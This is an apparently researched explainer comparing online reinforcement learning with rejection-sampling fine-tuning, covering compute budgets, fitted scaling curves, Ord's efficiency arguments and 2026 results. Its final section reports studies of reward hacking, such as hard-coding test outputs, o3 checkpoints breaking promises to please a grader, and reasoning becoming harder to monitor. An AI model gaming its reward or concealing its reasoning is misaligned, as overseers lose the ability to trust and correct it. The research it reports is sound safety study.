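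Most published totals leave out runs that failed. *CantoneseLLM v2* is an exception, reporting 775 GPU-hours of failed RL attempts on top of the 1,697. The Olmo developers lost at least one of their five days of RL to instability. *ANCORA* and the Indic report both exclude discarded runs, so their actual totals were higher.

Searching for good settings multiplies the compute further. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) lists about 11,300 H100-hours for a single RL run on a 32-billion-parameter model and about 67,600 for trying six values of one setting. Lambert puts single experiments in research on scaling RL at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), he warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for groups with fewer resources.

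Generating data offline in bulk can also take a lot of compute, even more than the RL run that follows. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, reports about 4.9 million GPU-hours for generating synthetic data on older AMD processors. The data was used for SFT and DPO, and to remove RL prompts that the model already solved too often. Even if one H100 did the work of ten of these processors, generating the data would have taken more than four times as much compute as the Olmo 3.1 RL extension. The total covers two model sizes and several purposes, so only part of it resembles the sampling that RFT needs.

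### Pipelines that use both methods

Large projects rarely choose between online RL and filtered fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 used them in turn, because R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages:

1. The developers collected a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and fine-tuned the base model on them.
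2. They ran GRPO with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
3. They sampled from the RL-trained model, filtered the results, and ran SFT on them together with examples of tasks that don't need long reasoning.
4. They ran GRPO again for 1,700 updates, adding rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The third stage is a form of RFT, applied after online RL had already done the exploration. Filtering and fine-tuning let the developers combine the resulting reasoning ability with writing and general conversation, which a verifier can't mark right or wrong. Generating the data took 5,000 GPU-hours, about an eighth of the RL compute for R1. It took so little compute partly because a compute-intensive RL run had already produced a model that reasoned well.

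In Stage 2, the developers handled ageing samples by setting GRPO's clipping limit at 10 instead of the usual 0.2, because a low limit stopped many tokens from contributing to the updates. Tian, Xie and Wei later found the same problem when they rarely refreshed their samples.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller models on samples from its RL-trained models, a process called distillation. These did better at reasoning than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek-V3's post-training also drew on the R1 series.

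*CoScale-RL* (2026) divides the work by problem instead of by stage. It first labels every problem unsolvable, then fine-tunes the model on a few worked solutions and tests it. Problems that the model solves often enough go into RL, with more rollouts for those that need them. For the rest, the developers collect more solutions for the next supervised stage, and the cycle repeats. This keeps problems on which every rollout would fail out of GRPO. In the last cycle, the developers retrain from the original model so that it doesn't forget earlier skills, much as Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model in every round of ReST-EM.

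Other 2026 projects also alternate the two. *Correctness vs Efficiency* trains a model to use tools through two RL runs and two SFT runs before the final RL runs, and *ANCORA* uses about 10 of its pipeline's roughly 300 GPU-hours for iterated SFT. In his talk, Lambert describes modern post-training as many rounds of generating new responses, scoring them, and training with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling.

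In these pipelines, SFT usually gives the model a usable starting point or consolidates what RL has found, and it costs little compared with RL. Because the methods run in sequence, the published results can't show what either would have achieved alone.

### A formula for the returns to online RL

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the pass rate grows as an online RL run uses more compute. They found that stable runs follow an S-shaped curve when compute is on a logarithmic scale:

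R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- C is the compute spent on RL, in GPU-hours.
- R_C is the pass rate after that much compute, measured on 1,000 problems held out from the training set.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

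The paper's largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The share of the possible gain achieved after C GPU-hours is 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B), which is 93% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. With an assumed starting pass rate of 0.30, the second 50,000 GPU-hours would have raised the pass rate only from 0.62 to 0.64.

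The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run stayed close to its predictions. The rest was fairly easy to predict because the curve had almost levelled off. The choice of formula still mattered. The power law that researchers normally use for pretraining, fitted to the same part of the run, gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem every time.

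A run that improves quickly at first can end up behind a slower one. The same recipe with 768 rollouts per update instead of 2,048 had a C_mid of only 2,542 GPU-hours but a ceiling of 0.610. The table shows values from the two fitted curves, again assuming a start at 0.30.

| Compute on RL | Pass rate, 768 rollouts per update | Pass rate, 2,048 rollouts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.54 | 0.37 |
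| 10,000 GPU-hours | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 GPU-hours | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves for online reinforcement learning and offline rejection sampling cross at a little under 40,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared the two methods at 10,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong one for a long run.

The ceiling also means that longer training can't make up for a weak recipe. The early version without the numerical-precision fix had a fitted ceiling of only 0.52, a level the final recipe would pass after about 4,000 GPU-hours. Some recipes did not approach their ceilings. One, based on DeepSeek's use of GRPO, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many rollouts hit the length limit.

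Once the researchers had a good recipe, single changes mattered much less. When they undid one design choice at a time, the speed changed but the ceiling stayed within their error margin of 0.02. But allowing rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, and also raised C_mid more than fourfold. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. The quality of the starting model therefore mattered more than any algorithmic choice in the final recipe.

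The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a high ceiling on the curve doesn't guarantee equal gains on other problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

Khatri and colleagues fitted only online runs, so their formula can't be used to estimate a ceiling for RFT. The direct comparisons of the two methods are too small to estimate one either. Chaudhry's GRPO runs took about 10 GPU-hours each, while Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits. One-round RFT would probably level off earlier, since extra compute can only add more samples from the same starting model or more passes over them. Yuan and colleagues' largest model reached a limit of this kind because its many correct samples contained few distinct solutions.

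### One bit per rollout

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI governance group AIGI, Oxford researcher Toby Ord uses information theory to argue that RL is an inherently expensive way to learn.

During pretraining, the model sees the correct next token at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each one can provide at most about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Much of the next token is predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. His rough check uses GPT-4, which has around 10¹² parameters that can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and which trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That also gives about 3 bits per token.

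In RL with a pass/fail verifier, the model gets at most one bit of feedback, and only after it finishes a whole rollout. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, this is at most 0.0001 bits per token. An agent working on a long software task might write a million tokens and so get at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending mostly on rollout length.

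He gives several reasons not to read too much into this. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and neither method necessarily reaches its limit. A partial-credit reward can carry more than one bit. Much of the information in ordinary text is useless, such as the exact wording of an online comment, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps. He suggests that the shortage of information limits breadth, so a model trained by RL may become very good at the tasks it practises but gain little elsewhere, unlike one trained on a wide range of text.

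The limit is exactly one bit only when the model succeeds half the time, because a verdict that the model could have predicted tells it less. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) gives the general rule. With k rollouts on a prompt, the useful information is k × H, where H is the entropy of the reward:

H = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

Here p is the pass rate. The first term is the information in successes and the second is the information in failures.

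| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | From successes | From failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 37.5% | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The limit applies equally to RFT, which learns from the same verdicts. The accepted solutions are long, but the model wrote them itself, so the only new information about which approach works is the verifier's decision to accept them. RFT gets less information from each rollout than online RL does, because it discards the failures. The loss is small on hard problems and large on easy ones. At a pass rate of 90%, about 70% of the information is in the failures. Ord's argument is therefore a reason to expect both methods to be inefficient, but not a reason to prefer RFT.

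Worked solutions from a stronger model avoid this limit because they contain steps that the student would rarely have written. This helps explain why distillation takes so little compute, and why *CoScale-RL* uses SFT for problems that the model can't solve. However, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* points out that only a fraction of the information in a demonstration is relevant to getting the answer right, yet SFT has to learn all of it. RL provides very little information, but nearly all of it concerns success. The paper suggests that this puts SFT at a disadvantage when only a few parameters can change.

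### Ten thousand times more compute

Ord's second argument, in the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, uses measurements of actual models to compare two ways of improving a reasoning model. A developer can use more compute for RL before release, or let the finished model write longer reasoning for each question (inference scaling).

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of accuracy on AIME, one plotted against RL training compute and the other against compute spent on reasoning at inference. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could see that each covered about a 100-fold increase. Over that range, longer reasoning raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. A later chart for o3 was consistent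 with this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

He then compared RL with pretraining. Each GPT generation has used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and other researchers had estimated that matching the benefit of that increase takes about 1,000 times more inference. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching one GPT generation through RL alone would take about 1,000,000 times more compute.

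RL had still been good value because it began as a very small share of the cost of training. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's RL already cost as much as its pretraining. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from a further tenfold increase, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap. Further gains would come mainly from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

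In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks that a model can already solve. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbered compute axes, and because OpenAI developed o1 and o3 when RL was so cheap that the company had little reason to make it efficient.

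Better algorithms can also steepen the curve. Epoch AI notes that the recipe of Khatri and colleagues has more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. In their fitted curves, the slope depends heavily on how much compute a run has already used. With the illustrative starting pass rate of 0.30, their largest run gains about 34 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute around its midpoint, twice the 16 or 17 points in the o1 chart. By 50,000 GPU-hours, the same curve is nearly flat, and more compute can add at most about 2.5 points. The o1 chart uses a different test, so the comparison doesn't show which slope is normal.

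Epoch AI estimates that once a model first reaches a given level of ability, the cost of that ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly through distillation. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI adds that the decline could slow, because very small models may never become good general agents and distilled models tend to be brittle.

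Ord's two arguments also fit together less well than they appear to, because a constant inefficiency can't explain why each further tenfold increase in RL compute achieves less than one in pretraining. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve on a chart with logarithmic compute would sit four tenfold steps to the right of the pretraining curve but have the same slope. RL would produce these smaller gains only if it became less efficient relative to pretraining as training continued.

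Longer rollouts could cause this. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer throughout training. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more updates. A gain that depends on the logarithm of the number of updates would then have half its original slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Ord's estimates imply that RL's slope is about a third of pretraining's, so growing rollouts could explain a good part of the difference. Training too long on a limited set of problems could explain more. Developers can reduce both effects by limiting rollout length and adding new problems.

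Ord compares pretraining and RL as separate ways to spend compute, but more pretraining may also change what RL can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that scaling laws for pretraining take the later use of the model as given, while those for RL take the starting model as given. Neither kind shows how extra pretraining changes the RL curve. To study this, the researchers pretrained chess models on data from human play, then trained them further using RL with checkable rewards.

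### Ord's forecast and the results of 2026

OpenAI's own data now contradict the idea that scaling up pretraining had stalled, which Ord's outlook partly depended on. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any RL. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

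Capabilities have kept rising, though they have not sped up by as much. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 that scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that long reasoning trained through RL has probably sped up general progress. Some recent models keep improving when given more compute per task than they ever used in training.

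Progress therefore did not slow in 2026, but this doesn't show that Ord was wrong about RL. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that RL can't cause a fall in pretraining loss, so part of the improvement came from something else. Tillman's point about long reasoning also agrees with Ord's view that RL has helped mainly by making longer reasoning useful.

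The gains also did not depend on an enormous increase in RL compute. The Chinese report quotes Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, relays his clarification that this figure includes RL. Ord estimated that pretraining models of o3's generation took about 10²⁵ operations, so these newer models used at most about ten times that amount for all of their training. This supports Epoch AI's view that developers have learned to get more from each unit of compute.

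Kaplan's article also roughly measures what RL has achieved by comparing models with similar pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the models' scores on Anthropic's index of general capabilities. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, although their pretraining losses were almost identical. GPT-4.5, which Ord says used about ten times more pretraining compute, had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137. At that stage RL was the better investment, as Ord had also concluded.

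The index doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because o1 and o3 also write much longer reasoning than GPT-4o when they answer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the tests used different settings for different models. Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts suggests that the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

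## How each method affects reward exploitation and human review

Online RL and RFT both reinforce whatever the verifier accepts, including answers that earn the reward without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking. For example, a model may hard-code the outputs that a function's tests expect, or pad an explanation until it passes a crude check. The training method could affect how fast such an exploit spreads and whether people can catch it before the model learns it.

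### How an exploit spreads

Suppose 1% of a model's rollouts use an exploit that always passes, and its honest attempts pass 25% of the time. Out of 10,000 rollouts, 100 exploits and about 2,475 honest solutions pass, so exploits make up 3.9% of the accepted samples. A model that learns to reproduce this mix will use the exploit almost four times as often as before.

In general, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of the exploit by its pass rate divided by the pass rate of honest attempts. The table shows the result of applying this rule repeatedly, assuming that the model reproduces the mix of accepted attempts exactly and that its honest attempts never improve.

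| Honest pass rate | Exploit rate at start | After one round | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 1% | 3.9% | 39% | 91% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% | 99% | nearly 100% |

One-round RFT stops after the first round, while iterated RFT continues to the later columns. Each online RL update changes the model much less than a full round of fine-tuning, but a run may make thousands of updates, and each new batch can contain the exploit more often than the last. Honest attempts usually improve during training too, which slows the exploit's spread.

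Limiting rejection sampling to one round does not prevent reward exploitation on hard problems. If honest attempts never pass, every sample that passes is an exploit with either method.

When one rollout in a group of eight exploits a flaw in the reward and the other seven fail honestly, GRPO makes the exploit more likely and the honest attempts less likely, which pushes the model further toward exploitation. RFT discards the failed attempts and trains only on the exploit.

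The methods differ most clearly on rare exploits. If the starting model uses an exploit once in 100,000 rollouts, an offline batch of 100,000 has a 63% chance of containing it at least once, and one example among thousands has little effect. An online run can sample the exploit later, after training on other problems has made it more common, as it can with rare correct solutions.

### Best-of-n and RL against a flawed reward model

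A direct test of this reasoning would train one model with RFT and another with online RL against the same flawed verifier, then count each model's exploits. The closest experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which compared PPO with best-of-n selection. Best-of-n selection draws n responses from a fixed model and keeps the one that scores highest.

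Human judgements cost too much for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and used its preferences between pairs of responses to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the proxy score with PPO and best-of-n while tracking the gold score.

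Under both methods the gold score rose at first, then fell as the proxy score kept rising. The researchers fitted a curve to each, using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- RL: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how much is lost by exploiting the proxy's errors, and their values differ between methods. Best-of-n usually gained more than reinforcement learning at a given distance from the starting model, but it also began to over-optimise sooner.

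RL, however, moves the policy much further from its starting point. The divergence under best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 only increases it from about 5.9 to 10. In RL without a KL penalty, each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. The results looked much more alike when they compared the methods at equal proxy scores. RL had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores early on, but later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that best-of-n is safer than RL at the same proxy score.

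Best-of-n also leaves out RFT's training step, because it only picks a response when the model answers. The reward was a graded score, so the result may not apply to a verifier that only marks answers right or wrong.

Later work confirms that optimising a proxy can go wrong even without online sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found cases in which best-of-n selection alone lowered the true reward as n grew, especially when the proxy was trained on noisy labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, which train directly on preferences and have no separate reward model to exploit. These methods also over-optimised, and Gao and colleagues' curve for RL fitted the results well.

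In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the limit depends on how much the proxy has learned. The best achievable gain grows roughly with

√(smaller of K and log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. Once K passes about log M, further movement risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The law held both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the starting model's responses by their proxy scores. The researchers did not run RL in these tests.

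One round of RFT has a natural stopping point, because its target is a fixed distance, log(1/p), from the starting model on each prompt. An online run has no such limit unless the developer adds a penalty or stops early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

### What longer RL does to a model

The evidence from longer training runs covers only RL, not RFT. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, on a task where a program can score each explanation exactly. After 150 updates with the exact score as the reward, the model's average score on new cases rose from 0.731 to 0.871, which shows that RL worked well with an accurate verifier.

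The researchers then weakened the verifier. When it checked whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision, the model learned to cite too many, in one case listing eight when only three mattered. Its explanations stayed a normal length, so a screen for unusually long responses would have missed the problem. A verifier that checked only the outcome gave no learning signal at 137 of the 150 updates, and the true score drifted down to 0.714. One other kind of gap in the verifier did no harm, so not every flaw leads to exploitation.

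*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between reward and accuracy on questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, it rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

Exploits like these are specific to one verifier, but longer RL might also teach a model a general habit of working out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this habit in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. OpenAI collaborated on the study with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

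A model that follows the grader's preferences and one that follows its developers' preferences will behave identically whenever those preferences match. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents in which the preferences conflicted. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

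| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended far more on the grader's supposed preferences. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the documents described a grader whose preferred coding style conflicted with that of users or developers, though its strength varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the gap changed little over the run.

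The researchers also tested two versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Training the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The result may not extend to other models. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, so it is weak evidence that the effect is absent but a good reason not to treat one o3 run as typical.

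One theoretical reason runs might differ is the variety of their training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, models mathematically why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in the training tasks can make reasoning about reward dominate by the end, even when it is very rare at the start.

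Neither argument clearly depends on online sampling. A strategy that passes on every kind of task also gains a larger share of RFT's accepted samples. But one round of RFT applies this selection pressure once, while an online run applies it at every refresh. None of these studies measured how much difference this makes.

### What people can check before training

RFT's clearest advantage for human review is that the whole training set exists before training starts. People can read samples, remove exploits and repair the verifier, then rescore the stored rollouts without generating new ones. In online RL, the model has usually learned from a batch before anyone could read it. R1-Zero's run, for example, produced a new batch of 8,192 rollouts about every 18 minutes.

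Reading everything is rarely practical, even with RFT. At five minutes per response, the 7,961 responses that Chaudhry kept from his mixed problems would take about 660 hours. Reviewers can read a random sample instead. If a share s of the data consists of exploits and the reviewer recognises each one, the chance of finding at least one in m responses is

1 − (1 − s)^m

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit in a random sample of rejection-sampled data, a reviewer has to read about 300 responses if 1% are exploits, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. Longer reasoning makes each response slower to read. Reviewers of online RL can also read samples at intervals, but the policy will have changed since it generated them.

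To find exploits that the verifier accepts, reviewers need their own judgement or a better test. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that rising reward can hide a growing share of exploits, and that the training record can't reveal them if the verifier accepts both exploits and honest solutions. This is true even though the record includes every prompt, response and verifier mark, along with the policy's parameters and gradients. The same applies to an RFT dataset, which holds only prompts, responses and the verifier's marks.

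Removing every exploit from the training data may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one wrong test case. To pass every test, the model had to write code that handled the wrong case specially. A system prompt encouraged this, and the model did it 28% of the time.

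The researchers then built a training set containing no exploits. They drew ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and had another language model filter out any remaining exploits. They removed by hand two or three exploits that the filter had missed, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples without the encouraging system prompt.

On new problems of the same kind, the model exploited the tests significantly more often than before training. The exploit rate fell when the researchers kept the original prompt in the training data. The final code was honest, so the increase probably came from the reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. Training without the encouraging prompt taught the model to think about passing the tests even when it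 wasn't asked to.

Training on the same examples increased exploitation in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already exploited tests often. In every model, removing the prompt led to more exploitation than keeping it. The researchers did not train on the code alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models exploit tests.

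This experiment resembles RFT because the model learned from its own filtered samples, but it did not include an online run for comparison. The experiment is most relevant when developers sample with one prompt and train with another, as in STaR's rationalization step, which removes the hinted answer before training. Ordinary RFT uses the same prompt for both, and doing so in this experiment reduced exploitation.

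Filtering on the reasoning removes some exploits but leaves those that are harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 accepted responses include 20 exploits, 10 of them disclosed in the reasoning. Removing those 10 halves the number of exploits, but every exploit left in the training data is then an undisclosed one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns of a similar effect in RL, where developers who repeatedly use the reasoning to find and fix flaws may end up favouring models whose reasoning reveals less.

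### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Reviewers rely on a model's written reasoning to see how it reached an answer. The same 2025 paper suggests that this reasoning may become less reliable as RL training increases, because the model would learn less of its writing from human text. R1-Zero's hard-to-read reasoning is an early example.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI indirectly measured how easily a reader can monitor a model's reasoning. They tested how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. A model that scores highly on either test could hide more from a reader. Better pretraining and some changes to the model's architecture improved reasoning without writing. Both RL and training on model-generated data could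 increase control over the written reasoning.

RFT may not avoid the problem, because it trains on model-generated data. But this data usually comes from the model being trained, and the effect may differ when another model generated it.

Other results show that RL has no single effect on the readability of reasoning. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that control over written reasoning fell quickly as models received more post-training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that reasoning sometimes becomes easier to monitor early in RL, but that the gain depends heavily on the training data, especially its variety.

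*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) applies supervised training and RL to the same models, which have 4 to 24 billion parameters, to make their reasoning easier to monitor. The supervised examples come from a teacher model. Supervised training runs for four passes and RL for one, because each RL pass takes more compute. Any difference in results could therefore reflect the source of the data and the amount of training as well as the training method.

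One round of RFT should change the style of reasoning very little, because its ideal target differs only slightly from the starting model at each token. The reasoning should stay about as readable as the starting model's, unless the filter selects for an unusual style. Online RL can keep moving the policy away from the starting model for as long as training continues.
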